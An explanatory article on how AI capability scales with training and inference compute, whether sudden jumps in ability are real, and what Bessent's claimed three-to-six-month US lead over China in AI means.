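# How AI capability rises with compute, and what a national lead of a few months is worth

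## A claimed lead of three to six months, and the terms needed to judge it

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap in capability between one country's best models and another's. Officials and analysts usually state it in months, and usually for the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. At a Wall Street Journal event in Washington on 14 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American lead at three to six months while dismissing a question that suggested China was catching up fast.

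The model that had impressed Bessent was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had announced a week earlier. It was a general-purpose model unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to about fifty organisations for defensive work but did not release it to the public. In the model's technical documentation, Anthropic attributed the decision not to release it to its "large increase in capabilities". Days before the event, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, had called Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the cyber risk.

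Bloomberg reported the remarks the same day, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Bessent told the audience, "This Anthropic mythos model was a step function change in abilities, learning capabilities." He then said more generally, "It's all logarithmic," and explained, "You go from x to the 10th power to x to the 12th." He concluded that it is then "very difficult to catch up". He also pointed to America's growing share of the world's computing power.

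### Four claims in one answer

Bessent's answer runs together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that ability jumped with this model and that progress in general is "logarithmic". This claim does not involve China, and measurements of models can settle it.

A claimed lead of three to six months should be testable, but it can be measured in two ways. It usually means the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. If the best Chinese model of April 2026 matched the best American model of December 2025, the lead was four months. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it can be quite different. A follower moving at half the leader's pace would need eight months to cover the same ground. The Miami Herald story paraphrases Bessent's figure, so it is unclear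 which measure he meant and whether he was counting Mythos Preview.

His claim that catching up is very difficult is in slight tension with a lead of three to six months, which means the follower has already reached the level the leader had last autumn or winter. Both can be true, since a follower can trail closely for years without drawing level, but a short lead is no evidence that catching up is difficult. Bessent himself told CNBC in May that he expected similar "step function" gains from Google and OpenAI, as reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If two competitors can repeat the step within months, it is not inherently out of reach, though both are American firms with very large computing budgets and a Chinese laboratory may find it harder. Anthropic, the developer, did not expect to be alone for long either, and wrote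 in its announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

Bessent has drawn strategic conclusions from the lead that do not follow from its size alone. In April he presented the model as something that would keep America ahead. In May he added that he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were leading, which makes the lead a source of bargaining power. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that by September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Even if correctly measured, a lead of a few months may be enough to patch the software of the largest banks but far too little to change a military balance.

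### Compute, the frontier and scores

"Compute" is short for computing resources. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts its training examples well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, lists the training run for the model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

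Running a finished model also takes compute, and the amount can be varied. Many recent models work through a problem in written steps before answering, and more steps often give better answers, so a model's ability depends partly on how much compute it uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes improvements since January 2025 increasingly to further training after the initial run and to compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger initial training runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that differences between leading models often show up more clearly when each has a lot of compute. A test that allows little compute can therefore make a lead look smaller than it is.

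The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, and usually only released models count. Mythos Preview is hard to classify because on 14 April only Anthropic and its chosen partners could use it. Leaving it out probably makes the estimated American lead shorter. Anyone who includes it should also consider which models Chinese laboratories had not released.

Benchmarks measure capability with fixed sets of tasks or standard procedures for scoring models. On the Arena, a popular benchmark, people vote for one of two models' answers, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used it to compare the United States and China in March 2026, before the announcement of Mythos Preview. The top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464. Stanford HAI described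 the gap of 39 points, or 2.7%, as having "effectively closed".

The percentage means little because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, which is close to a coin toss. The top American score had risen by 98 points in the previous thirteen months, and at that pace 39 points is about five months of progress. The gap can therefore be called "effectively closed" and still fit Bessent's claim of three to six months.

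One benchmark is weak evidence for either description, though. Stanford HAI also cites a review that found up to 42% of the questions in a widely used mathematics test were invalid, and research suggesting that developers can tune models to the Arena. This is why analysts are interested in a capability index, a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between China and America. In the March figures, this would have overstated the Chinese gap by ten points. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 49 points, while the best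 Chinese model trailed it by 39.

### Four shapes of curve

Suppose a developer multiplies its training compute by ten every year. The numbers below are invented, and the last three columns show different ways results might respond.

| Year | Training compute | Error rate under a power law | Score under logarithmic returns | Score with a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 40% | 30 | 0 |
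| 2 | 100 | 32% | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 25.6% | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 20.5% | 60 | 60 |

The compute column is exponential growth: the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Here each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 0.8, so E = 50 × C^(−0.097), where E is the error rate and C is compute. Real training roughly follows a power law on one measure, loss, which is a model's error in predicting text it did not see in training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), loss falls as a negative power of compute, of the amount of data and of model size.

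With logarithmic returns, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. In the formula S = 20 + 10 × log₁₀ C, each tenfold increase in compute (C) adds 10 points to the score (S). A doubling adds about 3 points, whether the developer is small or huge.

Unlike the others, the step shows no visible gain from added compute up to some threshold, then a large gain at once, then none again. Researchers call a real skill an emergent ability when it follows a similar pattern, staying near chance level in smaller models and appearing in larger ones in a way that the smaller models' results did not predict.

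Logarithmic returns are strongly diminishing returns. In the table, the first 10 points took 9 extra units of compute and the last 10 took 9,000, so each of the last points took a thousand times as much compute as each of the first. On an ordinary axis, the curve rises steeply and then flattens. Charts of AI progress very often use a logarithmic axis for compute, on which each equal step multiplies compute by ten. On such a chart the same curve becomes a straight line, which looks like steady returns.

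Progress can still look steady from year to year, as long as compute keeps multiplying. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that, as of November, training compute for frontier language models was growing fivefold a year, and the best score on Epoch's capability index had risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of models that reason in steps. Compute has thus grown exponentially while the score has risen roughly linearly. Compute is not the only cause of that rise, since developers also keep finding algorithms that get more out of each operation.

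### Reading Bessent's words against the curves

"Logarithmic" and "step function" describe different shapes. A logarithmic curve has no jumps, while a step function is flat except where it jumps. Bessent used one phrase right after the other, as if the second explained the first.

A charitable reading can reconcile them. Developers release models months apart, so the public sees a series of jumps even if ability rises smoothly with compute. If a developer went from 100 units of compute in the table to 10,000, its next model would score 60 instead of 40 and still be on the logarithmic curve. The exponents fit this reading, because if x is 10, going from x to the 10th to x to the 12th is a hundredfold increase. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the training compute of Mythos Preview, and at fivefold growth a year, compute at the frontier as a whole takes nearly three years to grow a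 hundredfold.

An average over many skills can also climb smoothly while one skill jumps. Finding exploitable flaws in software might be such a skill. If so, "step function" would be a fair description of the cyber results but not of the model in general.

Bessent may instead have meant "exponential". People confuse it with "logarithmic", partly because logarithmic axes are used to plot exponential growth. In that case capability itself would have to grow exponentially, but no common benchmark has a unit in which one model could be a hundred times as able as another. Researchers use exponents for inputs, such as 10^26 FLOP for a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecasts that the largest runs could use 125 times more compute by 2030. Under the table's logarithmic returns, that increase would add 21 points.

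Bessent's conclusion about catching up gets more support from "step function" than from "logarithmic". Under logarithmic returns, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays 10 points behind as the leader grows from 100 units to 10,000, even though the shortfall in compute grows from 90 units to 9,000. The leader therefore needs a lot of extra compute to pull away, and the follower can stay close comparatively easily. If some valuable ability instead arrives in a step, a follower just short of the threshold has none of it, so a 10-point gap could decide whether the follower has that ability at all.

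Testing the four claims starts with how much capability rises with compute, because the rest depends on it. The next questions are whether a sudden jump in an ability is real or comes from how it was scored, and whether progress over calendar time has jumped or sped up. A trustworthy measure of capability is needed before it is worth calculating a lead in months, finding out why careful people get different answers for the same model, and converting a compute advantage into time. Past forecasts about America and China, and older ones about the atomic bomb, the missile gap and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, then help show how far to trust the result. The strategic claim comes after that because it depends on how long the uses of a lead take and whether a short lead can become a lasting one.

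## Working out how much capability more compute buys

A developer can rarely afford to train its largest model twice, so it first estimates that model's performance from smaller ones. It does this with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters and the compute and data used to train it. Claims about how much ten times the compute will improve a model are usually based on such a formula.

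### Fitting a scaling law

Researchers first choose a measure of performance, which for the initial training run is almost always loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a test text. At a loss of 3, the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 5%, and at a loss of 2, about 14%.

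Researchers train many small models, varying the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Each parameter takes about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so training compute is roughly C = 6ND. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

For each amount of compute, the researchers keep the run with the lowest loss and plot its loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic. If loss follows a power law, L = k × C^(−a), then log L = log k − a × log C, which is a straight line with slope −a. Extending the line to the right gives a forecast of the loss for a larger run.

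A scaling-law forecast can easily be wrong, so careful researchers leave their largest runs out of the fit and check the forecast against them. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a law fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters was typically off by about 8% when predicting the loss of models with 60 to 600 million, compared with about 5% for the runs used in the fit.

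### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Two older formulas still shape how people talk about scaling, though both are now history. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when they spent compute efficiently, loss followed

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula sets no minimum loss, so with enough compute the loss would approach zero, although no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected the formula to fail at or before 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The largest known training run used several hundred times that much compute.

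Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor. Their formula, which researchers call the Chinchilla law after a model the team trained, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. The team fitted the five constants to more than 400 training runs.

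The two teams disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on four times as much data. This better split raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, from Gopher's 60.0% to Chinchilla's 67.6%.

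Later work corrected both formulas. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. It had left out those that encode the vocabulary, which make up a large share of very small models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the published constants fitted them badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected law is

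L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

In *Skaling*, the most recent revision of the formula, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) raised the sum of the size and data terms to a power, so that the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. On three large runs that they had held back from their own experiments, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On seven large runs from another team, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the new formula is better, but perhaps not by much at large scale.

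Hoffmann's advice works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio developers now often exceed on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more data is cheaper to run.

### What ten times the compute buys

With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 21%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Because the exponent is so small, an 8% error in forecasting the loss is as large as the effect of about five times the compute.

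The philosopher Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that these lines, which had persuaded developers to spend so much on scaling, show extremely poor returns. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Problems that computer scientists consider tractable rarely involve powers above three. Ord also pointed out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. In most fields, people would expect more than a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord thinks better algorithms do not change this, because they reduce the compute needed for any given quality but leave the curve just as steep.

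Ord's arithmetic is right, but he counts the unpredictability of text as the model's error. That unpredictability sets a floor on loss, and only the excess above the floor follows a power law, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, with compute split optimally between model size and data, ten times the compute cuts that excess by about 34%. Halving the excess takes about 50 times the compute, not a million. Returns still diminish, but much less sharply than Ord's calculation suggests.

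The floor also matters for forecasts. The middle column below comes from the corrected law. The last column extrapolates from the first two rows along a straight line on logarithmic axes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss under the corrected law | Loss on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 1.37 |
| 10^26 | 1.88 | 1.00 |

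By 10^26 FLOP the straight line is far below the floor of 1.82. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports the same error for a real model with 12 billion parameters, where a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low. The bottom rows of the middle column are also uncertain, because the law is based on much smaller runs.

Under the corrected law, raising compute a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, lowers loss by just 0.08, or 4%. Loss doesn't measure how useful a model is, so this figure alone can't show whether the extra compute is worth buying. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". For example, a model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, and halving the error rate raises that to 61%. Ord accepts a version of this argument,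 allowing that revenue could rise much faster than quality, in which case the spending could pay off.

Another reply is that AI keeps getting cheaper, though estimates of how fast vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that the price per token at a given benchmark score may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who estimate that the cost of a correct answer falls 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a harder one. Even the slowest of these rates cuts the cost by more than two-thirds in a year.

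But these are the costs of running models at a level already reached, while Ord's complaint is about the cost of reaching the next level. Lower running costs make each level more valuable once a developer reaches it, but they also help followers. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

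### From loss to test scores

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims. The first is that loss falls as a power law of compute, which experiments can refute. The second is that new abilities appear as loss falls. They consider the second claim the important one, but untestable as it stands, because its supporters do not say in advance which abilities will appear or when.

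Test scores respond to compute differently from loss because they have a bottom and a top. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and no model can score above 100%. As a model improves, it typically picks up a few easy questions, then the many of middling difficulty, then the last hard ones. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score makes an S-shape, which researchers often write as

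S = S₀ + (S_max − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

S₀ is the starting score, S_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B the steepness. With a start of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and B = 1, the numbers are:

| Compute relative to C_mid | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 99% |

The same tenfold increase in compute adds about 6 points near the bottom or top of a test's score range and about 31 in the middle. A test that is too easy or too hard can therefore hide most of a real gap between two countries' models, while a test of the right difficulty makes the gap look large.

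Predicting a score from compute takes two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to score, and the second is the main source of difficulty. Gadre and colleagues (2024) fitted simple curves relating loss to scores on 46 tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined those tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, alternately rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

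Small changes in method also affected the results. One test of common sense gave an irregular curve in Gadre's experiments and a clean one in another team's, which used a different number of answer options. For some tasks, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training data looked better. However, some failures were only apparent. A reading test showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

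Human forecasters have made large errors too. Hoffmann and colleagues cite 73 forecasters whose average prediction for the best MMLU score in June 2023 was 63.4%. Chinchilla exceeded that score more than a year before then.

Scores on single tasks are noisier than averages over many tasks, because averaging cancels out some of the irregularities. A forecast that a model with ten times the compute will be better overall is therefore more reliable than a forecast that it will be better at one skill, such as finding flaws in software.

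### Reinforcement learning

After the initial training run, developers now train models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program usually checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The usual measure is the share of problems solved, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted the S-curve above instead of a power law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Their C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone, and they estimate the ceiling from the data.

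Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The team fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results were close to the extended curve.

Methods differed in their ceilings, the level of performance that more compute would not get them past. Doing one step of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings. A larger model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. So a developer with a better method can outperform the one with the most chips.

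A forecast over a doubling of compute is a modest test, and this one was checked on the same kind of problems as those used in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested other kinds. They fitted both an S-curve and a logarithmic law to 200 steps of training, and the two were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic law, while the model also trained on coding began to level off, as the S-curve had predicted. Both laws did well on mathematics and less well on coding and planning.

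A good fit so far is therefore weak evidence about how far the gains will continue. Meta has reported logarithmic gains from reinforcement learning for its model Muse Spark, but the middle of an S-curve would look the same.

Some of the early gains also required little extra compute because reinforcement learning started from a small base, and developers cannot repeat that. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero as on the initial training. Multiplying that amount by ten raises total training compute by about a third, but multiplying it by ten again makes the new total about 3.5 times as large. Larger compute budgets may still justify devoting a larger share to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in its experiments that the best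 share rose from about 20% for models of 50 million parameters to about 28% for models of 680 million.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can also use more compute when answering a question. When OpenAI released o1, an early model that reasons in steps, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on competition mathematics. Each doubling of the compute used to answer raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

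Repeated attempts are the simplest case. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand make success almost certain. For one problem, this is another S-curve. A test mixes problems with very different values of p, whose curves steepen at different points, so the average score climbs more evenly and can look logarithmic over a wide range.

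Cheng and colleagues tested a model with 14 billion parameters on a set of planning puzzles. It solved 3.8% of them with one attempt at each and 34.0% with 1,024 attempts, an average gain of about three points for each doubling of attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved 9.9% with one attempt and 51.0% with 1,024. On most of the mathematics tests, however, the same kind of training raised the score for one attempt and lowered it for 1,024. Part of the benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore be that the model solves on the first attempt problems it could already solve with many.

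Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense only when the successful attempt can be identified. Someone attacking software can often do this by running each attempt and seeing whether it works, but there is no comparable test for essays or policy advice.

The amount of compute a model will use at run time affects how developers should train it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that if a model will make several attempts at each question, developers make the best use of their total compute budget by training on more data than Hoffmann's rule recommends.

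### Checking the axes of a chart

The meaning of a straight line on a chart of AI progress depends on which quantity is on each axis and whether either axis is logarithmic.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Meaning of a straight line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Each added unit adds the same amount | Training compute against tokens, for a fixed model size |
| Ordinary | Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | OpenAI's chart for o1 |
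| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase multiplies by the same factor | Kaplan's chart of loss |
| Logarithmic | Ordinary | Each added unit multiplies by the same factor | Training compute against years, when growth is exponential |

The line's apparent steepness means little because it depends on how the chart's axes are scaled. Ord noted that the compute axis on Kaplan's chart spans many powers of ten, while the loss axis spans only about half of one.

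The axis labels on a scaling graph matter as much as the scales. "Compute" may mean the compute used for all of training, for reinforcement learning alone or for producing one answer. If the horizontal axis shows years, the line combines growth in compute with better algorithms and reveals little about the returns to either. The vertical axis may show something other than performance. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), for instance, finds power laws for the best model size and training settings, which help developers use compute well but do not measure how much capability it adds.

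Bessent's "x to the 10th power to x to the 12th" leaves both x and the quantity being measured undefined. If x is 10 and the quantity is training compute, a hundredfold increase from 10^24 FLOP cuts loss by 21% under Kaplan's formula and by 4% under the corrected Chinchilla law. On the four-option test above, the same increase could add 61 points or under one point, depending on where the model started.

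## Testing whether a sudden jump in ability is real

All the scaling formulas above describe smooth curves, so none would produce the "step function change" that Bessent saw in Mythos Preview. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly or only seem to because of how people test them. Several experiments from that dispute can also help check a newly claimed jump.

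### The finding of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collects dozens of examples from earlier work. In a typical example, scores stayed near chance while training compute grew by several powers of ten, then rose sharply. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities first appeared.

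| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

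The last row shows why people found this striking. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the word-meaning test, and its developers suggested that a different model design might help. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design, just by being larger. The largest known training run is now far past these thresholds, having used about 200 times as much compute as PaLM.

Wei and colleagues noted that better training data or a better method can lower these scales. The LaMDA model in the first row, which its developers had trained to write out its working, was less than 1/300 the size of the first GPT-3 model that could do 3-digit sums.

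"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" anticipated the main objection, that scoring only exact answers can hide gradual improvement. On six of its tasks, it found that the probability small models gave to the right answer rose with model size, even while their scores stayed flat.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed that objection into a full explanation. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^10.

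| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between 0.80 and 0.95, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a fifth, while whole-task success rises more than fivefold. A small test exaggerates the effect. The model in the top row solves about one task in 165, so on a 100-question test it will score zero more often than not and look incapable of the tasks.

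Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they returned to exact scoring with many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

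They also found that the jumps claimed in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors, depended largely on how the tasks were scored. Exact match and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The team also produced jumps in image models, which nobody had thought had emergent abilities, by counting an image as correctly reproduced only if the error was below a cutoff.

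This is strong evidence that many reported jumps came from the scoring. It is weaker evidence that all of them did, and Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities. The largest model in the arithmetic test was also 26 times the size of the next largest, so the curve could bend between them without the test showing it.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

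In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under a softer metric but thought that this often misses the point. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is no use to them even if the metric gives it partial credit. This is a good argument about usefulness, but the underlying skill may still have grown gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, leaves open whether such an ability should still count as emergent.

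The sceptics have a harder time with prediction. A smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't help much if nobody knew beforehand which score would jump, or when. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. Wei pointed to a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Even the loss curve for that task bends sharply at a certain model size.

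*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides more systematic evidence. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematics word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong.

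Du and colleagues also found that the Brier score can mislead. It improved before the threshold, which looks like gradual learning, but was still no better than the score for giving all four options equal probability. In their version of the score, where lower is better, a model that confidently picks an option at random averages 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score without learning any answers. So when a jump disappears under a continuous metric, it is worth checking that the smooth part of the curve is better than an uninformed guess.

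In these results, the curve bends at the threshold, but scores then climb gradually as loss falls instead of jumping. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports something similar for an artificial memory task, where an ability appeared at about the same loss in models of different sizes. If developers know a threshold, they can forecast roughly when a larger model will cross it, because loss is fairly predictable. But a threshold from one project doesn't carry over to another, since loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Developers also can't use these results to find thresholds that no model has crossed yet.

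At least one sudden jump in ability is clearly real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Harder versions need more layers. The choice of metric doesn't create this jump, because a model with too few layers cannot solve the task whichever metric is used. This doesn't show that any particular jump in a frontier model is real.

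### Repeating the training run

Most charts of ability against size show one training run at each size. But training depends partly on chance, because developers start with random parameters and shuffle the training data. A number called the seed determines those random choices.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two clusters remained under a continuous measure of error.

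Suppose the chance that a run learns the skill rises steadily with model size, from 20% for a small model to 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A chart with one run at each size then has a 64% chance of showing a single clean jump from failure to success, at either the medium or the large size. It also has a 20% chance of showing a larger model without the skill when a smaller one has it.

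Zhao and colleagues could not train large models from scratch hundreds of times, so they took existing models from the Qwen2.5 family, randomised part of each one, and trained it further on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the 80 runs of the model with 500 million parameters split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or more. All runs of a model three times larger scored around chance or better. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model had relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the sudden change was more in following a format than in knowledge.

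The experiments don't fully support either side of the dispute. Individual models either had the skill or lacked it, which the scoring explanation alone would not predict. But the size at which a single series of models jumped in ability depended partly on luck. The addition task also had a true minimum model size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed the same kind of variation through training, using models with 14 to 410 million parameters, ten seeds for each size, and simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. In the repetition task, some of the smaller models never learned the skill, but all ten runs at each of the two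 largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

The team traced these jumps to attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens a model uses when predicting the next one. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence that small models can learn abruptly, but it is still unknown whether models also learn skills as complex as finding flaws in software this way.

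### Sudden changes during training

The best-known sudden change during training is delayed generalisation, or "grokking". In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half of the possible equations in a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 numbers. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all of those equations right. Its accuracy on the other equations barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

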